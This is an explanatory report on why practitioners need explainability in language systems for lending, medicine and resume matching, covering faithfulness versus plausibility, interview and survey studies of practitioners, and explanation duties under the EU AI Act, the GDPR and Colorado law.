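# Why practitioners need explainability in language systems for finance, medicine and resume matching

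## What an explanation of a language system is, and who asks for one

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field of computing that deals with human language, and an NLP system is software that takes human language as input or produces it. These systems range from small text classifiers, which sort documents into a few categories, to large language models (LLMs), which learn to predict text and can then answer questions, summarise, classify and write.

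The explainability of a language system is the degree to which a person can learn why it produced a particular output. Somebody may ask for that reason in each of the following invented cases. A bank uses a classifier to estimate the probability that a small business will default, based on the letter sent with its loan application. A hospital system reads discharge notes and flags patients who may soon need to come back. A recruiter gives an LLM four hundred resumes and a job advertisement and receives a ranked list.

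### Why modern systems are black boxes

Some older text models leave a trail that a reader can follow. Suppose the bank's classifier only counts words, ignoring their order, and feeds the counts into a logistic regression, a standard statistical formula:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …  and  p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The x's are the counts of each word in the letter, the w's are the weights the model has learned for those words, b is a starting value and p is the probability of default. Suppose b is −1.0, "overdue" has a weight of 1.5, "renewed" has a weight of −0.8 and every other word has a weight of zero. A letter with "overdue" twice and "renewed" once gets z = −1.0 + 3.0 − 0.8 = 1.2, so p is about 77 per cent. Anyone can redo the sum and see how much each word raised or lowered the result.

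Even here the weights can mislead. *Explainability in Practice* (Mohammadi, Bagheri and colleagues, 2025) points out that when several words tend to occur together and jointly predict an outcome, as disease codes do in discharge letters, the model spreads the credit among them, so each word gets a small weight. A less important word that occurs alone can then get a larger one.

A deep neural network, the kind of model behind today's LLMs, has no such list of words and weights. It turns the words into long rows of numbers and passes them through many layers, which combine them in ways more complex than simple addition. People call such a model a black box. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute the difficulty more to the lack of a human-readable path from input to output than to size, and say it arises with millions of learned numbers as well as with billions. In *Artificial intelligence explainability*,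 McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) note that a model's internal structure may not match the features a human would use for the same decision, so someone who could inspect all of it might still not understand it.

### The basic distinctions

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model works internally. It differs from explainability. A loan officer who learns that the word "overdue" raised a score has an explanation of that score, but may still know nothing about how the model works.

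Writers do not use "interpretability" and "explainability" consistently, though. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) treats them as synonyms, and *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) found that practitioners disagree about whether they differ. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek, 2020) treats interpretability as a property of the explanation, which must be compact and give one clear rationale. It calls a system explainable only if its model is interpretable by itself or comes with an explanation that is both interpretable and true to the model.

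Official definitions vary too. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, collects several. US agencies define explainability as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, asks that people affected by an outcome be able to understand how the system arrived at it. For the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, explainability is how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. A technical diagram might satisfy the US definition but would fail the OECD's if a borrower could not follow it. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, quoted in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (2021), complained that many people endorse explainable AI but "very few stop to check what they are agreeing to".

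Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output and shows, for example, why this letter got 77 per cent. A global explanation covers the whole model and might show which words tend to raise the score across all letters. One can apply a global explanation to a single case, but Markus and colleagues warn that it will be less accurate there than a local one.

A team can get an explanation in two ways. It can build a model that people understand by design, like the word-counting classifier above, so that the model is its own explanation. Or it can keep a black-box model, which is not understandable by design, and produce an explanation afterwards, called a post hoc explanation. The most common post hoc explanation of a text model is feature attribution, which scores each word by its influence on the output (LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods). A counterfactual explanation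 instead gives the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output.

Researchers disagree about whether to explain a black box after the fact or use an interpretable model instead. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues, as reported by The Next Web (2020), that post hoc explanations are often unreliable and can do great harm in fields such as healthcare, and that in many cases an interpretable model is just as accurate as a black box. If she is right about accuracy, the main reason for accepting a black box in those cases disappears. Markus and colleagues are more cautious and say there is sometimes a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that claims that a model is "inherently interpretable" have to be tested. Their example is attention, a set of weights inside many language models that some researchers took for a built-in explanation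 until others cast doubt on it.

Such a test checks for faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible regardless of whether the model was right or the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which a second component, trained on explanations written by humans, produces a text to accompany the model's decision. The text will probably read well, but it may not reflect how the model reached the decision.

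They also describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and they decide better with the system than without it, although the highlights never reflect the model's reasoning. An explanation can therefore be useful without being faithful. An unfaithful explanation can also be dangerous, as when a judge reads a prediction of reoffending together with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it. Readers cannot judge for themselves whether an explanation is faithful, because if they knew how the model reasoned, they would not have needed the explanation.

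Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will misrepresent the model on some inputs, and the practical question is whether it is faithful enough for a given task or type of input. Researchers still use these definitions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts both and also treats faithfulness as a matter of degree. The distinction matters more with LLMs because they can produce fluent accounts of their own answers on request. According to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), most evaluations of such accounts have measured how plausible they are.

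### Five parties and their questions

Five parties ask for explanations in banks, hospitals and recruitment, and they want different things.

| Party | At the invented bank | Question | Explanation that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The team that built the classifier | Does it work as intended, and where does it go wrong? | Local and global, throughout the system's life |
| Validator or auditor | A reviewer who took no part in building it | Is the model sound, and fit for this use? | Mainly global, before release and at later reviews |
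| Professional user | The loan officer | Should I act on this output? | Local, at the moment of decision |
| Affected person | The business that applied | Was this fair, and what can I do about it? | Local, after the decision |
| Regulator | The banking supervisor | Does the bank obey the rules and control its risks? | Mainly global, before approval and during use |

McDermid and colleagues divide the people who ask for explanations into narrower groups and also include insurers, courts and accident investigators. Their account of the professional user explains why a doctor or loan officer may press harder for reasons than a casual user would. The output does not affect these professionals directly, but they may be morally and legally responsible for its consequences. The person it does affect often never uses the system and learns of its output only through such a professional.

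People affected by a decision largely want an explanation so that they can act on it. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) lists among their questions "What could I do differently to get a favourable outcome next time?" In *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a study of public attitudes, participants wanted explanations so that they could spot errors, such as wrong data behind a poor credit score, and challenge the result. One American said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal."

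Validators are less familiar outside finance. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidelines on the risks of using models, in which supervisors call for people independent of the development team to assess whether a model is suitable and conceptually sound. The paper also cites advice from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors that auditors and supervisors will need fuller technical information than policyholders.

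One explanation can therefore serve one party well and another badly. If the bank refuses any loan that scores above 50 per cent, it would refuse the earlier letter, which scored 77 per cent. With one fewer "overdue", the letter would have scored about 43 per cent. This counterfactual is perfectly faithful to the model. It would alarm a validator, because it shows that the bank is judging credit by vocabulary, but it would teach the applicant only how to reword the letter, not how to become a better borrower.

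### Four purposes

The parties' questions overlap, so researchers also sort explanations by purpose. Adadi and Berrada's survey *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (2018) names four purposes, which Markus and colleagues summarise as justifying, controlling, improving and discovering.

To justify a particular decision is to give reasons for it, including when the law requires them. The bank does this when it tells the business why it refused the loan. McDermid and colleagues note that a feature attribution describes which inputs influenced the model, whereas a justification in the ordinary sense gives good reasons why they should have. Those reasons have to come from the people who chose the data and trained the model. Zerilli (2022) observes that most research on explainable AI has nonetheless aimed to help people assess whether a decision is justified, and has treated control and improvement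 as secondary goals.

Control means finding mistakes and correcting them. *Comprehensible Artificial Intelligence on Knowledge Graphs* (2024) retells a well-known case from image recognition, in which a classifier identified horses correctly because all the horse pictures carried a particular watermark. The flaw did not show in its accuracy, but an explanation exposed it. A hospital's text system could go wrong in the same way, for example by flagging patients based on the letterhead of the clinic that wrote the note.

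Improvement means using knowledge of why an output occurred to build a better model. Some of the people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed wanted explanations of unexpected outputs so they could improve machine translation systems. This purpose overlaps with control. Dhaini and colleagues place debugging under control, while *Comprehensible Artificial Intelligence on Knowledge Graphs* pairs it with improvement.

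Explanations can help people discover something new from what the model has learned. Markus and colleagues suggest that such insights could guide drug development or the design of clinical trials. In *A cold, technical decision-maker*, a few members of the public who were told about a system for diagnosing strokes worried that without explanations medical knowledge would disappear into the machine.

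Markus and colleagues think the list leaves out the common motive of checking that a model has some other property, such as fairness, privacy or robustness. They add that explanations cannot guarantee such properties and are not necessary for them. For example, the recruiter could test whether the LLM favours men by swapping the first names on the resumes, running the ranking again and comparing the two lists, without an explanation of either.

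### What counts as high stakes

Explanations take time to design and read, so not every system needs them. Markus and colleagues say they may be worth the effort when a wrong output would do serious harm, or when the system has not yet been shown to work in practice and its users still need convincing. They accept that the effort may outweigh the benefit when a model has no significant impact or has a good enough record.

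An output is "high-stakes" when it can harm someone's health, finances or livelihood, as the outputs of the invented bank, hospital and recruiter all can. McDermid and colleagues use a similar term, "critical", for systems that directly affect human well-being, life or liberty. Both labels depend on how people use the output. The LLM that ranks the recruiter's applicants might also draft the firm's newsletter, but hardly anyone would ask for an explanation of the newsletter's wording.

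## What practitioners say they need

The most detailed evidence on what builders of language systems want from explanations comes from interviews that Dhaini and colleagues conducted between December 2023 and September 2024 and published in October 2025. They contacted 94 people, found through earlier contacts, referrals and sites such as LinkedIn. Fourteen agreed to talk, and a further referral added a fifteenth. Ten of the participants worked in industry and five at universities. The participants lived in nine countries and had two to ten years of NLP experience.

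All participants answered the same questions, which they had seen in advance. The researchers labelled passages in the transcripts and grouped the labels into themes. This method, reflexive thematic analysis, depends a good deal on the researcher's judgement, and they accept that another team might find different themes in the same transcripts. They approached only people who had already worked on explainability or interpretability. Teams that had never tried to explain a model were unlikely to be included, so the need is probably less common than the study suggests.

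Seven of the fifteen participants thought that "explainability" and "interpretability" could mean the same thing. Ten linked explainability to a model's outputs, and ten linked interpretability to its inner workings. People from industry used simpler and more consistent terms than the university researchers. Most participants wanted agreed definitions, and one data scientist thought these were especially helpful for consumer-facing tools or tools that can affect people's lives.

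### A requirement for seven of fifteen

Dhaini and colleagues asked practitioners whether explainability in their past or current projects had been a main requirement (essential to the system) or an added feature (something that improved users' experience and trust). Seven called it a main requirement, five called it an added feature, and three had not considered it as either.

These numbers are too small to give a rate for the industry. Even in a random sample, seven out of fifteen would fit a true share anywhere between about 21 and 73 per cent, and these fifteen were not chosen at random. Dhaini and colleagues warn readers not to generalise from their percentages. "Essential" is also a loose word, since a team can treat explanations as essential because a client asked for them, even if no regulator or committee would have stopped the system without them.

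Of the seven, the paper identifies four, all of whom had worked on high-stakes projects.

| Interviewee | Job and employer | Field of the project | Recorded motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3 | Machine learning and NLP engineer at a medium-sized software company, US | Resume matching | Debugging the model |
| I10 | Staff data scientist at a large order and delivery platform, Germany | Medicine | Users' lack of trust and understanding |
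| I14 | AI model steward at a large financial services firm, Canada | Finance | Users' lack of trust and understanding |
| I15 | Data scientist at a large software company, Germany | Finance | Users' need to understand predictions, and continuous improvement of the model |

I10, who gave the fullest account, said explainability was "a definite requirement" in a project that used medical data, because the users wanted to see which features the model based its decisions on. I15 also described a demand from users. In I3's case, an engineer wanted to find out what was wrong with the model. None of the four gave legal compliance as a motive, although all of them worked in fields with substantial regulation.

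Four interviews are too few to conclude that finance and medicine need explanations for the people who use a system, while recruitment needs them for the people who build it. The only representative of resume matching is an engineer, and engineers debug models in every sector. Only I14 worked for an organisation in the field in question. I10's employer delivers orders, and I10 also mentioned insurance projects in which explanations helped to show why a model accepted or rejected a claim.

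The contrast is also weaker in the paper's text than in its table of motives. The table records only lack of trust and understanding for I14, but the text lists I14 among the people who wanted explanations to debug a model, and places that work in the legal domain instead of finance. Similarly, the text mentions debugging for I6 and I7, but the table lists both under justification alone. According to the text, then, I3 and I14 had a motive in common.

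The study's interviewee counts are also inconsistent. The description of the sample gives ten people from industry, while the passage on limitations gives nine practitioners and six people from research institutions. The most likely cause is I9, a data scientist at a start-up research laboratory, who could count as either. These inconsistencies do not undermine the basic finding that some teams in these fields treat explainability as a requirement, but they do mean that conclusions should not depend heavily on any one interviewee's motive.

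The study also did not include any doctors, recruiters, loan officers or job applicants. I10, who reported that medical users wanted to see the features behind a decision, was a builder describing other people's needs. I4, a consultant, said that clients such as doctors and patients "fear" models that give no reasons, and that explanations help "to remove the blockage", but doctors might have described this differently.

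Justification was the most common motive among the fifteen practitioners. Dhaini and colleagues sorted their answers by Adadi and Berrada's four purposes, and a person could have more than one. Thirteen people had justification as a purpose, five had control and one had improvement. Nobody was classed under discovery, although I12 mentioned extracting knowledge from the model. Justification is a broad category here, covering users' trust, stakeholders' acceptance, the writing of moderation rules and compliance with regulations. Only I6, a data scientist at an American software company, named compliance.

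### What makes an explanation useful

The interviewees most valued faithfulness and simplicity (how easily a reader can follow the explanation). Some also wanted explanations that help with debugging, for example by pointing to the data behind a wrong decision.

Faithfulness and simplicity can conflict. Suppose a model weighs two hundred words in a loan application. A list of the top three is easy to read but may leave out most of what influenced the score, while a list of all two hundred is more complete but nearly useless to a loan officer. Dhaini and colleagues suggest that laypeople tend to prioritize simplicity, while developers may care more about faithfulness.

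The interviewees relied on a few familiar methods. Eight mentioned SHAP and seven mentioned LIME, both of which alter the words of a text and measure how the output changes. Six mentioned gradient-based methods, which calculate how sensitive the output is to each part of the input. The paper adds the SHAP and LIME counts and reports that all fifteen people used methods that alter the input. That total is correct only if nobody used both SHAP and LIME, but the paper also says that people used "either or both".

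Only four of the fifteen practitioners considered the methods they used sufficient for their goals. Most of their projects involved classification, for which SHAP and LIME are well suited. Dhaini and colleagues think these methods need too much computing power and memory to apply directly to LLMs, so teams that have since moved to LLMs may be even less well served. The interviews do not settle that, and the researchers plan a separate study.

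A more recent survey seems at first to contradict this dissatisfaction. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method of any kind, on text or other data. About 44 per cent said the method had helped significantly with their goals, and 32 per cent said it had helped moderately. Only one said it had not helped at all.

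The two results are compatible because the questions differ. SHAP can help an engineer find a bug and still fall short of what a client needs. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part, and that earlier research found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

Their other answers give some reason for that worry. To check whether the explanations were correct, 44 per cent said they had compared them with expert knowledge, 35 per cent had used a quantitative measure and 12 per cent had run a user study. Nearly a quarter had not checked. Most of that group assumed the explanations were right because they matched expectations, which tests plausibility, not faithfulness. Comparing an explanation with expert knowledge has a similar weakness, since a model can reach an answer by a route that no expert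 would take. More respondents had picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented (53 per cent) than because rigorous research supported it (29 per cent).

Practitioners may say they value faithfulness yet have no reliable way to tell whether an explanation is faithful. In the survey, 44 per cent said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and the same share had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users. These were the two most common complaints.

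### What gets in the way

Dhaini and colleagues drew mainly on the people from industry to list ten challenges in six groups, along with seven possible remedies. They present the two lists separately, but the table here pairs each remedy with the challenge it is most relevant to.

| Group of challenges | What the interviewees described | Remedies they proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts and theory | No agreed terms or guidelines; explanations that make sense to developers but not to clients; uncertainty about what regulations demand | A precise specification of what regulations require; explanations tailored to each kind of user |
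| Computing resources | High demands on processing and memory; explanations that arrive too slowly for live use; common methods that become infeasible for LLMs | Methods that need less time and memory |
| Performance | Models that are explainable by design often perform worse | None |
| Evaluation | No standard measures and few benchmarks; human-written explanations to compare against are scarce and costly | Benchmarks for particular tasks and fields; datasets that include human explanations |
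| Tools | Software libraries that nobody maintains properly | Better maintained libraries that also cover tasks such as text generation; a shared open-source platform |
| Language and field | Poorer explanations for languages other than English; engineers who lack the medical or other knowledge to make sense of an explanation | Only in part, through explanations that take account of the user's knowledge |

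Most of the remedies involve better tools and tests. None addresses the loss of performance, which the interviewees considered most serious in medicine and law, where a system needs to be both accurate and explainable. Rudin disputes that the loss is unavoidable, but many practitioners report it from experience.

Practitioners described the same difficulty in earlier interviews about machine learning in general. Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024) interviewed fourteen practitioners from eleven companies, nine of them German, for *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* Seven said that making a model more explainable often makes it less accurate. Nine mentioned risks to security and privacy, which are not among the ten challenges in the NLP study. One of these nine gave the example of a car insurer's fraud detector, where explaining in detail why the system flagged a claim would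 also teach fraudsters how to avoid being flagged.

The most common complaint, from ten of the fourteen interviewees, was that models are hard to explain to people without technical training. Seven complained that there was no standard approach, so each project had to work out its own. Habiba and colleagues found that data scientists used SHAP and LIME with technical and legal colleagues but had no comparable standard method for end users. Practitioners in both sets of interviews therefore needed different explanations for different people, although one set covered language systems and the other mostly covered cars and general AI services.

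A team that accepts explainability as a requirement still has to write it in a form that somebody can test. *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (Habiba, Mauser and colleagues, 2026) describes how eight practitioners at the lorry maker Daimler Truck tried to do this for a safety feature called Active Side Guard Assist. They thought aloud as they gathered requirements, specified them and checked the result. At each step they applied several established techniques, including interviews, brainstorming, diagrams and walkthroughs.

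The eight participants had no common idea of what an explanation was, which caused trouble from the first step. When they brainstormed, they drifted towards performance and safety, which they knew how to measure. When they wrote specifications, they mixed up explainability with fairness, transparency and accountability, and were unsure how anyone could verify what they had written. By the final step, they were often discussing whether the wording was clear instead of whether an explanation would help a driver or engineer. No lawyers took part, and the participants struggled to turn legal terms into technical ones.

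The exercise involved eight people at one lorry maker, and the researchers call the findings early, so it is weak evidence about banks or hospitals. It does illustrate the first row of the table. A requirement such as "the system shall respond within two seconds" can be tested as written, but "the system shall explain its recommendation" cannot be tested until someone decides who will read the explanation and what that person should be able to do afterwards.

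Practitioners ask for benchmarks and usable explanations, but researchers mostly give them more methods to choose from. Moshkovitz and colleagues used an LLM to classify the claims in 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences. About 77 per cent proposed a new method, and 11 per cent reported a study with human users. The team checked 25 of the LLM's answers by hand and agreed with 88 per cent of them, which is accurate enough to trust a gap of that size.

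### Why compliance looks like a minor reason

In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 58.8 per cent of the 34 respondents said their explanations were meant to increase trust. The same share wanted to understand patterns in data, and 52.9 per cent wanted to debug or improve a model. Only three people (8.8 per cent) named compliance with regulations. Taken at face value, this would suggest that legal pressure contributes little to the demand for explanations.

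By contrast, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) report in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* that "a very large proportion" of the practitioners they interviewed gave compliance as a main reason for needing interpretability, though they do not say how many. These older interviews covered 22 practitioners from 20 companies. The paper sorts their goals into three groups: checking and improving models (which includes auditing and legal checks), supporting decisions and discovery, and gaining trust.

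| Study | Participants | What the researchers asked about | Who named law or compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, 2020 | 22 from industry, 8 of them in finance or healthcare | When, why and how interpretability plays a role in their work | "A very large proportion" |
| Habiba and colleagues, 2024 | 14, nearly all from companies that build or use AI | How they judge whether a system needs explainability | 4 |
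| Dhaini and colleagues, 2025 | 15 in NLP, 10 of them from industry | Their main motivations and objectives | 1 |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2026 | 34, 24 of them from academia | The intended goal of explanations in one recent project | 3 |

Neither the question format nor the exclusion of some respondents explains the low figure for compliance in the latest survey. Respondents could choose several goals, so they could select compliance without giving up trust. Moshkovitz and colleagues excluded nine people who had used only interpretable models, some of whom might be expected to work for regulated firms. Only one of the nine named compliance, and including them brings the share to just 9.3 per cent.

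The make-up of the sample matters more. About 71 per cent of the 34 respondents came from academia and 18 per cent, or six people, from industry. University researchers seldom need a bank's compliance department to approve a new method. The published results do not break the goals down by employer, so the share among the six people from industry could be anything from none to half. Respondents could also say that their explanations were for machine learning specialists, experts in another field or non-experts, but the reported answers include no category for regulators or auditors.

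Academia cannot be the whole explanation, however, because two-thirds of the people in the NLP interviews came from industry and only one of the fifteen interviewees named compliance as a motive. The wording of the question seems to have mattered, because Dhaini and colleagues asked about motivations and objectives, and people answered with what they hoped to achieve. The people from industry did bring up regulation as an obstacle when discussing challenges. They said they found it hard to tell what laws such as the European Union's AI Act required of them, and proposed a clear list of legal requirements as a remedy.

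Some of what practitioners report as a need for "trust" may also be a need for compliance. A data scientist in banking told Hong and colleagues that he had gradually won the trust of internal audit, including the legal, compliance and fair lending teams. As they became more comfortable with his explanations, they gave him more freedom in his choice of models. He could have truthfully ticked "enhancing trust" on a questionnaire, even though the people whose trust he needed were there to enforce the rules.

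People who work under strict rules may also leave them off a list of needs because they take them for granted. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, interviewed twenty finance professionals between April and November 2025 and asked them to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed. Some ranked compliance low, but when asked why, they described it as a "given", something their company would have settled before anyone compared the other four. Rankings and lists of goals are bad at detecting such conditions because people use them to report what they are still deciding.

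The last difference is the sector. Eight of the 22 people in the 2020 interviews worked in banking, finance or healthcare. In the 2026 survey, about 10 per cent of those who gave a research area chose healthcare and medicine, and finance had no category of its own. Of the four people who told Habiba and colleagues in 2024 that explainability was a legal or regulatory requirement, two worked in the car industry and one built systems for insurers. For *Explainability as a Compliance Requirement*, Shah, Hussein and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten engineers in safety-critical fields about AI tools that turn written requirements into design diagrams. They similarly found that unexplained outputs created compliance risks, as well as a lot of manual checking. They had set out to ask about compliance, though, which made them more likely to hear about it.

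The survey figure is therefore a poor guide to what a bank or hospital needs, though it fairly describes the 34 mostly academic projects it covers. The interviews in finance suggest that the need for explainability depends on the regulator, even within one sector. According to Evite and colleagues, a consultant who certifies AI systems said that a financial firm would not get approval without explainability. Most of the twenty interviewees worked in Europe. One who described a market in Asia, where the rules on automated decisions were still weak, said that regulators there hardly ever asked how a model worked.

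## How a need becomes a condition of release

A client, an internal reviewer or the staff who use a system may insist on knowing how its model works, even where regulators rarely ask. Explanations become a requirement when any of these people can block the release of a system that lacks them.

### Who can stop the release?

A team can tell whether explainability is a requirement or only a feature by asking who could stop the release if the explanations were missing. It is a requirement if the team can name someone who has that power and would use it. If the system would be released anyway, with explanations promised for the next version, explainability is a feature, even if the project documents call it essential.

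Explainability is a condition of release only if someone would block the release without it, however much other people want explanations. An engineer may badly want them for debugging but have no say over the launch date, while a purchasing manager with no interest in AI can require them by adding a line to a tender. Seven of the fifteen NLP practitioners called explainability a main requirement, but their answers did not show who could have stopped their projects. For the resume-matching engineer who wanted explanations for debugging, they were a condition of release only if someone would have refused to ship a model that the team could not debug.

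Reviewers also have to be able to refuse a system when a deadline is close. If they have the formal power to refuse but grant an exception every time, explainability is again an optional feature rather than a requirement.

Non-functional requirements are what software engineers call properties, such as speed and security, that concern how well a system does its job. Habiba and colleagues describe explainability as an emerging non-functional requirement and say that engineers lack adequate guidance on how to specify it.

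### From commission to complaint

Suppose the hypothetical bank wants to replace its word-counting classifier with a neural network from an outside supplier. The network will read loan letters from sole traders, who run a business in their own name, and a loan officer will see its score before deciding. Four pressures could make explanations a requirement for this project: legal duty, internal approval, refusal by clients or users, and the cost of unnoticed errors.

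The bank is the supplier's client, so it can be the first to refuse the system. If it requires explanations as a condition of purchase, a supplier who cannot provide them loses the sale. The contract also limits which explanations are possible later. If the supplier offers the network only as an online service that takes in a letter and returns a score, the bank can still use LIME and SHAP, but not gradient-based methods, which need access to the model's internals.

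Teams should consider their legal duties when they write the specification, though they can easily overlook them until the first complaint. In *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, Loredan (2026) links the right to an explanation to Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. That article requires organisations to build data protection into the design of their systems. A safety expert in the car industry similarly told Habiba and colleagues that explainability belongs in every stage of development, from requirements to testing.

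The harm from undetected errors matters most when the team chooses a model. The network may have learned to refuse faxed letters, because most of the faxes in its training data came from businesses that later failed. If this flaw makes a bank refuse 20 sound applicants each month, a bank that finds it in testing loses a few weeks of work, while a bank that finds it after a year has wrongly refused 240 people. With an interpretable model, a reviewer might see a large weight on "fax" straight away. But errors that nobody notices produce no complaints, so this pressure seldom stops a release unless someone remembers an earlier failure or has the job of looking for the next one.

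The need for explainability most clearly becomes a requirement when a system needs internal approval, because the independent reviewers who validate the model can refuse to approve it. Banks have such reviewers partly because their regulators expect it. A recruitment firm may have none, which leaves the decision to a manager who also has a deadline to meet.

Even if the loan officers had no vote on the launch, they can ignore the score after release, and the bank will then have wasted its money. Approval can also continue after release, with someone signing off on each decision. An architect of AI systems for online shops told Habiba and colleagues that "the business leader has to approve the decision", because people are still far from leaving the process.

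The affected person has no say in the release. But a sole trader refused by a bank can complain, and the complaint may reach a regulator or a court. That possibility gives the bank's compliance staff a reason to block a system before anyone complains, as long as the sole trader has some legal right.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 divides its duties mainly between providers and deployers. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the amended definitions. A provider develops a system, or has somebody develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The bank's supplier is therefore a provider and the bank is a deployer, but a bank that built its own model would be both. The recruiter with the four hundred resumes may also be both,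 because Article 25 gives a provider's duties to a company that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples. The entry on credit covers people, so it would include the bank's network when the applicant is a sole trader but not a limited company. It excludes fraud detection. AI in regulated products, including many medical devices, can also count as high-risk under Annex I.

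Article 13 requires the provider to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly. The provider must supply instructions that cover, among other things, accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, the system's ability to help explain its output. The provider owes this duty to the deployer, so it gives the sole trader no direct rights, and it does not require a reason for each score.

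Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, guard against relying on it too much and override it. A loan officer who sees only "77 per cent" would struggle to do this. Explanations are an obvious way to help, but the article leaves the choice of method to the provider.

Only Article 86 gives the affected person a right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. These explanations concern the individual decision, but they may not have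 to describe how the model reasoned. A bank might argue that it complied by saying that the officer relied heavily on a score from the letter and that cash flow was the main concern.

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted in July, postponed Articles 13 and 14 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Private companies' systems on the market before the relevant date stay exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new units of the same type and model, so a supplier could sell an unchanged resume ranker in 2028 without meeting Article 13.

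It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is elsewhere, so as written it has applied since the general start date of 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. Until December 2027, a company could tell a refused applicant that no system yet counts as high-risk, and it is unclear from the new dates whether that would be correct.

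The European Union gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. A provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard can presume it has met the corresponding duty. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have so far published one harmonised standard, on quality management. No harmonised standard yet defines how much transparency is enough.

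No outside body will have to approve a credit scorer or resume ranker before release. Among the Annex III uses, the 2026 regulation provides for outside assessors only for biometric systems, such as face recognition. Providers of the other systems assess themselves. So the person who can stop a release on legal grounds usually works inside the company and acts because an authority might intervene later.

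### The GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The GDPR has applied since 2018 and does not depend on a list of high-risk uses. It binds the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Where a contract or the person's consent makes such a decision lawful, the controller must let the person ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the result, as *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) recounts. The article does not mention giving reasons for the decision. The preamble refers to a right to an explanation but is not binding, and lawyers disagreed for years about whether the right existed.

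Much of the argument concerned Article 15, which entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the decisions' significance and expected consequences. The EU Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025 that a company can't meet this duty by describing its system only in general terms.

SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts how an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. She asked how the firm had made the assessment, and an Austrian court found that she had not received meaningful information. According to the Court of Justice, a controller must explain to the person "the procedure and principles actually applied", clearly enough to show which of her data was used in the decision and how.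 Handing over the algorithm or listing every step of the calculation is not enough, because she could not follow either. The Court suggested that it might help to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

The Court also ruled that if a controller believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A supplier's refusal to share details would not by itself excuse the bank, so the bank needs a contract that gives it access to them.

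The GDPR right has a large gap because it covers only decisions "based solely" on automated processing. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the Court narrowed this gap by treating a credit score as an automated decision where the lender gives it a determining role. The rule would probably still apply to a bank whose loan officer approves every refusal the network suggests, but it might not if the officer really weighs the letter. The sole trader could then lose the GDPR right to an explanation of the score.

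Article 86 of the AI Act could fill that gap, since it also covers decisions people make based on an AI system's output, but it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring. EU consumer credit rules in force since 20 November 2026 give borrowers a right to an explanation whenever automated processing was involved. If Górski is right, Article 86 will matter more to job applicants than to borrowers.

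### Colorado's law

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the United States has no general right to an explanation. However, lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, and New York City has rules on automated hiring tools. Colorado has gone further with an AI law that its legislature re-enacted in May 2026. From 1 January 2027, the law will require explanations of "consequential decisions", including decisions about loans.

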